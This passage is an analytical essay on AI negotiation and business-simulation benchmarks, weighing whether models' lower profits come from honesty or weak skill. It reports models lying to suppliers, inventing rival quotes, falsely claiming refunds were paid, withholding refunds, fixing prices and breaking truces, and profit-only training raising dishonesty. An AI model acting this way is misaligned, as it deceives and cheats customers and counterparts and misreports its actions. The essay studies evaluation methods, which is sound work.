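Leaving the vending machine empty is a dominated move only if the agent has drinks in storage or can easily afford some. An agent with $40 left might reasonably save it for the daily fee. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8's machine was often mostly empty, while Opus 4.7 kept its machine stocked. To rule out caution as the reason, we would need to know how much cash and how many stored drinks Opus 4.8 had on those days.

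Opus 4.8's reasoning about "premium positioning" suggests that it overpriced the Coke because it misjudged the market. A kind of honesty towards competitors, at the expense of customers, could produce the same result. Opus 4.8 sometimes agreed with competitors to keep prices up, and an agent that kept such a promise while the others undercut it would also charge too much and sell nothing.

Ethical restraint remains a strong possible explanation only for the supplier prices. Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers, and a made-up quote from a competing supplier can bring the price down. But Opus 4.8 might also have haggled badly without ever reaching a point where a lie would have helped, or overlooked a cheaper supplier. We can't tell which from the final prices alone.

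This ambiguous failure could also be one of the most expensive. Opus 4.8 paid about twice as much as Opus 4.7 for stock. At double the price, an agent that spends only about $12 a day on stock, or $4,368 in total, overpays by $2,184, which is the whole difference between the models at High effort. So the list of failures shows that Opus 4.8 lacked skill, but it doesn't rule out that its honesty cost it a lot of money.

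### One training change with two effects

Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.7 on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, which try to cheat or manipulate the model. It later found that this training had also contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed the training for Opus 4.8. The new model no longer showed the same misconduct in Vending-Bench, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

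This is a plausible cause of both the better conduct and the lower balance, but we can't tell from it how much one contributed to the other. That would take results for all four combinations of business skill and willingness to lie, and the two models cover only two.

| Max effort | Willing to lie | Won't lie |
|---|---|---|
| With the business skills | $10,937 (Opus 4.7) | Missing |
| Without the business skills | Missing | $2,992 (Opus 4.8) |

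Opus 4.7's published balance was $10,937 and Opus 4.8's was $2,992, a difference of $7,945. Suppose a model with Opus 4.7's skills and Opus 4.8's honesty would have earned $10,000. Honesty would then account for $937 of the difference and weaker skills for $7,008. If the same model would have earned only $4,000, honesty would account for $6,937 and weaker skills for $1,008. The published balances fit both cases equally well. More runs of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would make those balances more precise but wouldn't show how much the hypothetical model would earn.

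The table also oversimplifies the problem. Opus 4.8 is a new model, and it probably differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways that affect its score. The business skills may also have consisted partly of lying. If training rewards an agent for low prices, and false quotes get low prices, the agent learns to make false quotes as part of learning to negotiate. Removing the training then removes one habit that an evaluator could call either a bargaining skill or dishonesty.

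The individual failures support the higher guess for the missing model, an honest agent with Opus 4.7's skills. Such an agent would presumably have avoided the scams and kept its machine full, since neither requires lying. Anthropic wrote in May that it was working on training to improve business capabilities while keeping behaviour ethical, which would be an attempt to build that model.

Claude Opus 5, which came out two months later, had the high score but not the honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 has no section on Vending-Bench, so we can't tell whether the new training failed or Opus 5 never received it.

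### Conduct and score across models

Results from other models show that conduct and score are only loosely related. The table below covers six models, and some of the evidence is thin, as discussed after the table. Balances are from the single-player test, and the Arena column compares only models that competed with each other.

| Model | Single-player balance | Arena | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
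| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Ahead of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Clean tactics, accepted no price-fixing |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 at Max, $5,787 at High | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ahead of Fable 5 | No deception found, joined price-fixing |
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | | Deceived suppliers and a customer, attempted price-fixing |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 at Max, $7,971 at High | Behind GPT-5.5, ahead of Opus 4.8 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
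| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Behind GPT-5.6 Sol | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 at every effort setting | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Lied to a supplier, proposed price-fixing |

Three of the models that misbehaved also set records. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that Opus 4.6 beat the previous best balance of $5,478, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 also told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and deceived suppliers about how much it had bought before. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 then raised the record. Other results count against the conclusion that Vending-Bench rewards lying and that an honest model is bound to do badly.

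Fable 5's results weaken that conclusion. Besides lying to a supplier, it proposed price-fixing and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock. Yet Andon Labs found that its single-player balances were well below those of Opus 4.7 at every effort setting, and in the Arena it finished behind Opus 4.8, which behaved better. An agent can be willing to cheat and still run the business badly, so treating a low score as a sign of honesty would overrate Fable 5's honesty.

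GPT-5.5 is the case that matters most to the question of whether honest agents can compete. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays the result from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who cited Andon Labs. OpenAI made GPT-5.5, so Altman had an interest in describing its tactics as clean. But Andon Labs' later post on Fable 5 supports part of his account. Across five Arena runs, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices, and finished ahead of both Claude models.

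GPT-5.5's single-player result is less impressive. Mikhail Doroshenko, in a newsletter that collects benchmark scores, lists it third of 35 models with $7,523.84. Opus 4.7 made $3,413 more at Max effort. GPT-5.5's honesty might explain part of that gap, but Opus 4.7 could also have been better at buying and selling. GPT-5.5's Arena result shows that an agent with few reported lies can beat one that lies often, at least in that setting, but GPT-5.5 may still have given up some profit by behaving well.

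Good conduct in the Arena may not require giving up any profit. Suppose three machines sell a drink that costs each operator $1, and 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine, dividing equally if the prices are the same. At $2 each, every operator makes $30 a day. Two of them now agree to charge $2.68. If the third stays at $2, it sells to all 90 customers and makes $90. If it joins the others, it makes about $50. Refusing to fix prices is therefore both honest and more profitable, so even an agent with no scruples would refuse.

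The example has some basis in the Arena, where customers almost always pick the cheapest option, and where Andon Labs saw Opus 4.8 raise its main drink prices by about 34% after an agreement. But it leaves out retaliation. Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war against competitors who didn't keep to the agreed prices, and a price war could make refusal expensive over a year. We don't know how competitors would have responded to GPT-5.5's refusals, so we can't say whether the refusals lost it money or made it money, and therefore can't call them ethical restraint.

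It would be risky to fill in the conduct column from a general test of behaviour and use the simulation only for the score. For example, Anthropic put Opus 5 through about 3,200 simulated investigations, in which another AI model looked for bad behaviour, and found it the best-aligned Claude model to date. In Vending-Bench, however, Opus 5 invented quotes and ignored refund requests.

This may be partly because the investigations covered few situations like the Arena. Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to review the assessment, and the review recommended acknowledging the limited coverage of settings with several agents. Vending-Bench also differs in instructing the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. To find out whether honesty lowered a business score, an evaluator has to check how honest the agent was in that simulation.

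### How much could refunds cost?

Withholding refunds is the only kind of misconduct with published dollar amounts, which allow a rough estimate of the cost of restraint. TechRepublic reports that over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, paid $655. If both figures cover all six runs, that is about $1.40 a run for Opus 5 and $109 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

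If Opus 5 had followed the rule that GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have followed, and had paid the same amount in refunds, it would have finished each run about $108 poorer, or 1.5% of its balance of roughly $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol paid its refunds and still won the July round with about $7,400, as TechFeed reports. Refunds therefore cost little compared with the differences between the models' balances.

The $108 could understate the cost of the rule for two reasons. First, the full cost is everything customers were owed, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have refused some valid requests. If it paid only a quarter of what customers were owed, the total owed was about $437 a run. Second, a refund in the first weeks can cost more than its face value, because the agent has little cash and needs it for stock. This matters less later, because an agent with thousands of dollars can already fill its machine.

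We can allow for both problems by doubling the $437 to about $870. If refund requests are about as common when an agent has no competitors, that would be 11% of the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the single-player comparison at Max effort and 40% at High effort. Even with these deliberately high figures, refunds can't explain most of why Opus 4.8 did so badly at Max effort.

No similar figure exists for false quotes, which probably matter more. A refund costs the price of a drink or two, while a lower supplier price saves money on every drink in the order and often on later orders. To calculate the most an agent could save this way, Andon Labs would need to know the lowest price each simulated supplier would accept from an honest buyer and from a lying one. The effect of price-fixing is even harder to estimate, because it can raise or lower an agent's profit depending on who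 keeps the agreement.

### Few runs and several kinds of misconduct

Most of these comparisons use about five runs per model, so a single bad decision, such as the $9,000 membership, can change a model's average a lot. The order of two models whose balances differ by a few hundred dollars, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, could easily change in another set of runs.

Five runs are also too few to show that a model never lies. A model that lied to a supplier in 40% of runs would have about an 8% chance of telling no such lies in five runs. Each run contains thousands of messages in which a lie could appear, but those messages aren't independent. An agent that decides early on to be honest, and writes that in its notes, may stay honest all year, while another copy of the same model decides otherwise.

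Andon Labs also reports that, in other business simulations it uses internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Opportunity explains some of that difference too. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and an agent that rarely writes to its competitors has few chances to collude with them. Andon Labs therefore compared the share of emails that were about coordination, and Fable 5's share was still more than double Opus 4.8's. This is stronger evidence of a difference in propensity than the number of cartels, because it accounts for how much each agent wrote. Evaluators could similarly count lies to suppliers per negotiation, so that an agent that places a few large orders doesn't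 look more honest just because it negotiates less often.

The price-fixing also shows that "clean" and "dishonest" are too simple as labels for a model. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 system card that Andon Labs had found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour it had seen in other recent models. Andon Labs' own post, however, describes Opus 4.8 fixing prices, although less often than its predecessors. Opus 4.8 wouldn't lie about refunds but would join a cartel. Fable 5 would lie and join a cartel but wouldn't commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

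GPT-5.6 Sol also has a mixed record. It paid refunds, but suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic counts 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the third model in that round. Breaking a truce is dishonest towards the competitor, but it gives customers a lower price. A single misconduct score for refused refunds, false quotes and broken truces would combine acts that harm different people.

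In the choice model from the previous section, this means that an agent needs a separate weight w for each kind of harm, and the cost of restraint has to be worked out separately for each kind too. Honesty towards suppliers might have reduced Opus 4.8's profit a lot, and honesty about refunds hardly at all. Opus 4.8 showed no restraint when it joined a cartel, so restraint can't explain the profit it lost by charging too much. Andon Labs thinks that when Opus 4.8 did hold back, it was more worried about consequences than about ethics.

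### A shop with real customers

The same ambiguity came up in Project Vend, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's office and gave customers excessive discounts. A discount isn't a dominated move, because the customer gains what the shop loses. The agent may have been generous or eager to please, or it may have failed to work out that it was selling at a loss.

A real shop has one advantage over a simulation for telling generosity from low capability, because its customers exist and the agent has a reason to be kind to them that may not apply to simulated customers. An evaluator could compare the agent's discounts with losses that helped nobody, such as buying stock that no one wanted. A generous but skilled agent should give money away to customers but otherwise run the shop well, while an agent that can't do the sums should lose money in both ways.

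Tests in real shops are also slow and hard to repeat. Andon Labs had installed seven physical vending machines in offices by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Each serves different people who ask for different things, so two agents in two offices don't face the same test.

In the second phase of Project Vend, the shop got much better at what Anthropic calls "good-faith business interactions". Anthropic hadn't trained any of the newer models specifically to run a shop, so an agent can get better at business without the kind of training that Anthropic blames for some of Opus 4.7's dishonesty. But the instructions had changed too, so the agent may have learned to work out what a discount would cost, or it may only have received clearer instructions about when to refuse one.

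## Negotiations in which the evaluator knows both sides' limits

To judge the prices that Claude Opus 4.8 paid its suppliers, we would need to know the lowest price each supplier would have accepted. In many negotiation tests, the evaluator sets both sides' reservation prices and so knows these limits. The evaluator can then work out how much an agent could have gained and at what point in the negotiation it lost that money.

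### Dividing up a shortfall

Suppose two buyer agents, C and D, each negotiate ten times and may pay up to $60 each time. In eight of the negotiations the seller would accept as little as $40, so each has $20 of surplus. In the other two the seller would accept no less than $70, so no price suits both sides. A buyer that captured all the surplus would earn 8 × $20 = $160.

Agent C buys at $44 in five of the eight possible deals and walks away from the other three and from both impossible ones. It earns 5 × $16 = $80. Agent D buys at $48 in all eight, but also pays $68 in both impossible negotiations. It earns 8 × $12 − 2 × $8 = $80. Both agents average $8 per negotiation and fall $80 short of the maximum, but for different reasons.

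| Where the money went | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Refused deals inside the bargaining zone | $60 | $0 |
| Conceded surplus in deals that closed | $20 | $64 |
| Accepted deals at a loss | $0 | $16 |
| Refused deals when there was no zone (correct) | $0 | none refused |

Restraint explains some of these losses much better than others. When Agent D pays $68, it breaks its owner's limit and the seller also loses $2, so an honest or cautious agent would have no reason to make that deal. Agent C's three refusals left both sides with nothing, so generosity can't explain them, and honesty could only if closing the deal had required a lie. More likely, Agent C held out too long.

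The surplus Agent D conceded is harder to interpret, because honesty, caution, generosity and weak haggling could each explain why it paid $48. An evaluator who wants to know whether restraint lowered a score should therefore look at the conceded surplus first.

### Walking away and giving in

The five models that Bergemann and colleagues tested were good at walking away when no price fell within both sides' limits. As buyers, they accepted a price above their own limit in at most 0.40% of cases. As sellers, they accepted one below their limit in between 0% (o3) and 2.30% (GPT-4.1) of cases. The instructions had forbidden loss-making deals and told the agents to calculate their gain before deciding, so these rates show that the models can follow such instructions, but they might do worse without them.

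With so few losses, nearly all the difference between models came from refusals and conceded surplus. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the weakest buyer, captured about 21% of the available surplus, and o3, the strongest, captured about 46%, counting the deals they failed to close. If Gemini-2.5-Flash had closed as many deals as o3 on its usual terms, it would have captured only about 24%. Refusals therefore account for about 3 of the 25 percentage points between them, and conceded surplus for the other 22.

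The researchers also divided the listings into five groups by price. The stronger models captured a similar share of the surplus in every group. The weaker ones did well only on expensive items, where the bargaining zone was wide enough in dollars to absorb their mistakes.

Bergemann and colleagues plausibly interpret an even record as a sign of skill, but a fixed reluctance to lie could also make a record uneven. An agent that won't lie to save $2 might lie to save $200, and would then capture a larger share on expensive items. The evaluator could test this by checking whether false claims become more common as the price rises.

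Their training experiments show how models can become eager to close deals without any concern for the other side. They trained two small open models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, in two stages. In the first stage, the models imitated example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. In the second, the models negotiated with a fixed, stronger model and received rewards for the results. They then closed more deals than after the first stage, but lost some of the extra surplus.

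Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from irrationally accepting a bad price. They suggest penalising deals beyond the agent's own limit, varying the opponents, and teaching the models to respect limits before rewarding them for profit. An evaluator who tested only the final models might call them generous or timid, when they had learned that closing deals earned a reward.

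### A counterpart that follows a script

When two models negotiate, one may get a good result only because the other is weak. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test in which the model negotiates with a scripted counterpart whose limits and strategy the evaluator has set.

Before each negotiation, the program draws the counterpart's hidden type, which consists of a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent sees only the counterpart's prices and messages. In each round it can make an offer, accept or reject, and it can't take back a concession.

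A seller counterpart never accepts less than its limit. Above the limit, it is more likely to accept if the offer is higher, if it is urgent, or if time is running out. The agent's recent pattern of concessions also affects whether it accepts. If the seller doesn't accept, it usually lowers its price by some fraction of the distance to its limit, plus a little random noise. A seller with a limit of $40 that last asked $60 and concedes a fifth of the distance will next ask 60 − 0.2 × 20 = $56, before noise. Urgent and conciliatory sellers concede a larger fraction, and aggressive ones a smaller one. If the agent keeps offering less than the limit, the seller may eventually walk away.

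A language model, GPT-5.2, writes the accompanying message only after the program has fixed the price. The script has six versions, which differ in how much the messages reveal about the counterpart and how strongly the counterpart reacts to the agent's behaviour. One version is erratic and another is hostile.

Because the researchers know every rule, a computer can calculate the most profitable strategy, called the reference optimum. It works backwards from the last round, finding the best move in each possible situation and using the resulting values to find the best moves in the round before. Zhang and colleagues stress that this strategy is the best one against this program and may not be the best way to negotiate with people.

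The study tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each, along with simple programs that always concede a fixed fraction of the distance to their limit. The table shows six of the models and the best of those programs.

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Surplus captured in closed deals | Surplus captured overall | Share of reference optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
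| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 22.2% |
| Concede 30% each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 42.7% |

Twelve of the 13 models never agreed to a deal when there was no bargaining zone, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, did so 0.17% of the time. Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so almost all of these models' shortfall came from conceding surplus.

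GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, refused nearly half of the possible deals, but probably not out of caution. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues had agents run a small trading business and work out their profit from the resale price, handling costs and overheads. GPT-4o-mini walked away 66% of the time, but it lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed. A cautious agent would refuse too many good deals without accepting so many bad ones.

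Honesty probably explains little of any model's shortfall on TERMS-Bench. The published formulas for the counterpart's decisions contain prices, time, urgency, stance and the pace of concessions, but no term for what the agent claims. If the simulator follows these formulas throughout, an agent can't get a better deal by inventing a rival quote.

TERMS-Bench helps interpret the results of Vending-Bench, where GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7 and reportedly behaved better. On TERMS-Bench, Opus 4.7 captured 66.0% of the surplus and GPT-5.5 captured 60.6%, so better haggling may explain at least part of Opus 4.7's higher earnings on Vending-Bench. Running Opus 4.8 against the same script would show whether it too haggles badly when lies don't help.

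### Telling the agent what it couldn't know

Even a skilled buyer will concede some surplus because it can't see the seller's limit. To find out how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues repeated the negotiations. In one condition, they gave the agent the exact probability of each hidden type, calculated from the negotiation so far. In another, they told it the type outright.

The improvement from the probabilities measures how much the agent had lost through poor inferences. The further improvement from learning the type measures how much it had lost through uncertainty. The researchers call any remaining distance from the reference optimum "control", meaning the failure to act well on full information. The table gives the researchers' figures. The three parts add up to 100% of the gap, so where they reported only two, the third is calculated by subtraction.

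| Share of gap | Poor inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

A part can be negative. Once Opus 4.7 knew the counterpart's type, it did slightly better than the reference, which is possible because the computer calculates the reference using rounded values. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the exact probabilities than without them.

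This experiment helps separate caution from other explanations. A buyer that is cautious about losing a deal may accept $50 because it doesn't know whether the seller would go lower. Once it learns that the seller would accept $40, it can push harder with less risk. A buyer that avoids hard bargaining out of fairness or concern for the seller should still hold back after learning the limit, so its shortfall would remain in the control part.

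By that reasoning, generosity and scruples about hard bargaining can explain hardly any of Opus 4.7's or Grok 4.20's shortfall. They could explain some of Opus 4.6's. They could also explain GPT-4o-mini's in principle, but its loss-making deals are evidence against this. The part of the shortfall that comes from uncertainty doesn't prove caution, because even a bold and skilled agent would earn less without knowing the seller's limit.

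Generosity may still partly explain another result. All 13 models captured less surplus from counterparts whose messages revealed their stance than from similar counterparts whose messages didn't. The difference ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the agents to concede too much. They treat this as a failure to use information, but people often return a friendly gesture on purpose, and an agent trained on human writing might do the same.

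### Lies and arithmetic alongside the score

TERMS-Bench doesn't measure whether an agent's messages are true. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures honesty and several abilities in the same negotiations, using scenarios adapted from business school courses. In one, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate over salary, start date, location and other terms, and each has private instructions stating what every term is worth to them.

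A separate language model counted the false factual claims in each transcript by checking them against both sides' private instructions. The researchers also recorded whether each agent correctly calculated its own payoff from the final agreement and whether it followed the required output format. A judge model rated each agent's reputation, meaning how suitable it seemed for repeat business. The table shows seven of the 13 models, each playing against all the others.

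| Model | Share of surplus | Lies per 100 messages | Own payoff correct | Valid format | Reputation (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 22.6 | 99.6% | 98.6% | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7% | 39.9 | 94.6% | 98.8% | 63.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% | 26.8 | 83.0% | 68.3% | 63.2 |
| Grok 4 | 52.1% | 11.3 | 93.5% | 100% | 61.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 32.9 | 5.4% | 98.6% | 62.6 |
| Grok 3 mini | 44.9% | 5.8 | 80.6% | 100% | 56.4 |
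| o4-mini-high | 41.4% | 19.7 | 95.8% | 97.8% | 57.5 |

Grok 4 captured more than half of the surplus while lying much less than most of its competitors. Across all 13 models, the correlation between lying and share of surplus is about 0.24, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with so few models.

Zhu and colleagues then compared the two sides within 3,270 deals that covered several terms and left both sides better off. After allowing for which models were playing, a side that told one more lie per message than its opponent got 3.23 percentage points more of the surplus. That is a very large difference in lying. Gemini 3 Pro told about 0.41 more lies per message than Grok 4 in these scenarios, which would correspond to about 1.3 points. By comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and the weakest model, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, was about 18 points.

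So honesty seems to have worsened agents' results only slightly here, but the true effect could be larger. The researchers didn't control how much each agent lied, and agents might lie more when they are losing. The comparison also leaves out failed negotiations. It leaves out negotiations over price alone too, where many models lied more and a lie might gain more. In the price-only scenario, o4-mini-high told 46.8 lies per 100 messages, compared with 6.4 when there were several terms.

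o4-mini-high captured 51.3% of the surplus in the price-only scenario and 36.5% in the others, where it rarely lied. Honesty may not fully explain the lower share, because the model also seems to have been bad at finding trades that suit both parties, such as a later start date in return for a higher salary. When two copies of it negotiated a job offer, they realised only 78.0% of the surplus available to the pair, while 23 pairs of business students averaged 87.4%. Honesty towards an opponent can't explain that shortfall, because the missing surplus went to neither side.

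Grok 3 mini was the most honest of the 13 models and had the third-lowest share. Zhu and colleagues also gave the models a planning aid that kept a private summary of the offers so far and suggested the next move. When both sides had this aid, Grok 3 mini's share rose to 51.4% and its lies fell slightly, to 5.0 per 100 messages. Because it reached an equal split without lying more, poor planning explains much of its earlier low share.

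The measures of honesty and ability aren't fully independent. The judge counts a false claim about an agent's own budget or limits as a lie, whether or not the agent meant to deceive. GPT-4.1 calculated its own payoff correctly only 5.4% of the time, so some of the claims counted as lies may have been mistakes. A confused negotiator can therefore look dishonest in this test, whereas a confused player looked kind in the public-goods game.

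A good negotiator might also accept less money to keep a supplier's goodwill, which will look like weakness in a one-off test. Within a deal, the side with the better reputation rating tended to capture a smaller share. Still, GPT-5 had the highest share and one of the two best reputations, so an agent can do well on both.

### Misleading the other side and still losing

A lie is most useful to someone who knows more than the other party, and *Used Car Salesbots?* varied what each party knew. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Sometimes both sides knew both reservation prices, sometimes only the buyer or only the seller did, and sometimes each side knew only its own. There was always a price that both sides could accept.

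A judge model rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against one's own interest), with 2 meaning that the model withheld information without lying. All five models scored below 2 when they knew more than the other side, mostly because they made misleading claims. GPT-5.5, which had reportedly used clean tactics in Vending-Bench Arena, averaged about 1.36 overall, only a little above Opus 4.7's 1.11.

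When only the seller knew both sides' limits, sellers captured between 28% and 42% of the surplus, although standard theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of it. The researchers think the sellers drifted towards the uninformed buyers' bold opening offers. The sellers' profits were low because they bargained badly, and they were also dishonest, with honesty scores between 1.04 and 1.25.

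In the study, all five models earned about half of the surplus despite their different honesty scores. This result doesn't show whether honesty reduces an agent's share, because a model that plays both sides will average about half of the surplus as long as its deals close. To test that, agents with different levels of honesty would have to negotiate with each other.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its own profit as the only reward. Training it as a buyer lowered prices by 45% of the surplus and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller raised prices by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. With one method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer was accepting deals at a loss, so the seller's high profit depended partly on the buyer's incompetence.

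It is less clear that the trained models lied more. In one example, a version trained to play both roles sent nearly the same bland pleasantries as the untrained model but offered different prices. The judge could see the true limits, so it might have rated an aggressive price as misleading even when the wording hadn't changed. An honest agent could also ask for a high price. To separate lying from aggressive pricing, an evaluator could have the judge rate the messages with the offers removed.

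### A reference optimum for honest agents

TERMS-Bench's reference optimum maximises profit and gives no credit for honesty. This matters little if false claims don't affect the counterpart, but with a counterpart that believes bluffs, the same kind of reference would count every refusal to bluff as an error.

Suppose a scripted seller will accept no less than $40 and the buyer may pay up to $60. The seller drops to $48 for a patient, honest buyer and to $42 for one who invents a rival quote. The buyer can therefore gain at most $18 if every move is allowed and $12 with honest moves only, so restraint costs the buyer $6. We can score four buyers against each of these maximums.

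| Buyer | Gain | Share of unrestricted optimum | Share of honest optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, haggles well | $11 | 61% | 92% |
| Honest, haggles badly | $6 | 33% | 50% |
| Lies well | $17 | 94% | 142% |
| Lies badly | $11 | 61% | 92% |

The unrestricted optimum makes the good honest haggler look mediocre. The honest optimum corrects this and shows that the bad haggler lost half of what it could have gained without lying. A score above 100% means the agent used a forbidden move or the evaluator got the optimum wrong. But the bad liar and the good honest haggler still have the same score, so the evaluator also has to read the messages to tell them apart.

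The computer can calculate the honest optimum by working backwards through the rounds as before, leaving out the forbidden moves. Deciding which moves to forbid is difficult. A rule against false statements lets a buyer stay silent about its limit, while a stricter rule might require a truthful answer if the seller asks. If the seller then refuses to go below $57, the buyer can honestly gain at most $3. An agent that gained $3 would score 17% with every move allowed, 25% under the rule against false statements, and 100% under the stricter rule.

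Disclosing its limit may not hurt a buyer much, though. *Used Car Salesbots?* includes negotiations in which each side knew only its own limit and others in which the seller also knew the buyer's. For all five models, the buyer's share was 15 to 18 percentage points higher when the seller knew the buyer's limit. The sellers learned the limit from the experimenters and might have distrusted a buyer who volunteered it. Even so, an evaluator who assumed that a seller would exploit the information would have set the honest optimum too low for these sellers.

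### Whether scripted counterparts resemble real ones

An honest optimum is therefore only as realistic as the scripted seller. A real supplier might telephone the supposed rival, take offence at a low offer, or remember a broken promise. In TERMS-Bench the counterpart walks away only from offers beyond its limit, so an agent can bargain hard between the two sides' limits with little risk. Caution that would be sensible with real suppliers loses the agent money there for no benefit.

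Zhang and colleagues made the test somewhat more realistic by repeating it with price data for 831 Amazon products. The ranking of the 11 models they retested stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.90), which suggests that the results don't depend on the invented prices. However, the counterpart followed the same rules as before. Each model's bargaining style also changed much less across the six versions of the script than styles differed between models. The researchers acknowledge that they still need studies with people.

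PieArena allows a limited comparison between human and model opponents, because GPT-5 negotiated with business students as well as with other models. When haggling over the price of a property, it captured 60.3% of the surplus from the students, close to its 63.1% against other models in a different price-only scenario. In a job negotiation with several terms, it captured 46.2% from the students, compared with 60.3% from other models across that scenario and a licensing one. GPT-5 had the planning aid in both cases. The students had just been coached for this kind of negotiation and the analysis covered only 40 sessions, but the 14-point difference suggests that an agent can do worse against trained people than its results against other models would indicate.

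## Changing only the model or only the instructions

Even with a scripted seller, an agent's scruples can cost it as much money as a lack of skill would. Another way to tell the two apart is to repeat the negotiation, changing only the model or only the instructions. If a stronger model earns more under the same instructions, the weaker one probably lacked skill. If the same model earns more when allowed to bluff, it was probably holding back before.

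### Three instructions and two models

An agent makes $7 a case when it haggles honestly with the wholesaler from the earlier examples, $12 when it invents a rival quote and $2 when it pays the list price. The evaluator writes three versions of the agent's instructions. One forbids false claims, one doesn't mention them, and one permits bluffing as part of an agreed game.

| Profit per case | Lying forbidden | Nothing said | Lying permitted |
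|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, lies unless forbidden | $7 | $12 | $12 |
| Skilled, honest unless permitted to lie | $7 | $7 | $12 |
| Skilled, never lies | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| Picks at random, obeys bans | $4.50 | $7 | $7 |
| Always pays the list price | $2 | $2 | $2 |

With no mention of lying in the instructions, three of these agents would each get $7. Across all three versions of the test, no two agents have the same row of results.

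Changing the instructions doesn't change what two of the agents earn. We can tell the one that never lies from the one that always pays the list price only because we know that $7 is the best honest result. In a simulated business nobody knows the best honest result, so the evaluator also needs to change the model. If a stronger model earns much more without lying more, the first model probably lacked skill.

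It's best to run every model under every version of the instructions, because permission to lie helps only an agent that can use it. Suppose the strong model is honest unless permitted to lie, and the weak model always pays the list price. Permission raises the strong model's profit by $5 and doesn't change the weak model's. An evaluator who tested only the weak model would see no effect from permission and might conclude that the model has firm principles.

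Statisticians call the difference between the two gains, here $5 − $0 = $5, the interaction. With equal numbers of runs in each combination, its margin of error is twice that of the average effect of permission, so measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many runs.

Researchers should assign each agent's model and instructions at random. If people choose their own, those who ask for a tough negotiator may also own better things or want more money for them.

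### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which people were randomly assigned a model but chose their own instructions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each person's answers went into their agent's instructions. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

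Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people later met to exchange the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

In the mixed markets, Opus agents completed an average of 2.07 more deals than Haiku agents (p = 0.001). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model didn't matter. Items were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.057). For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). For example, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65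 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

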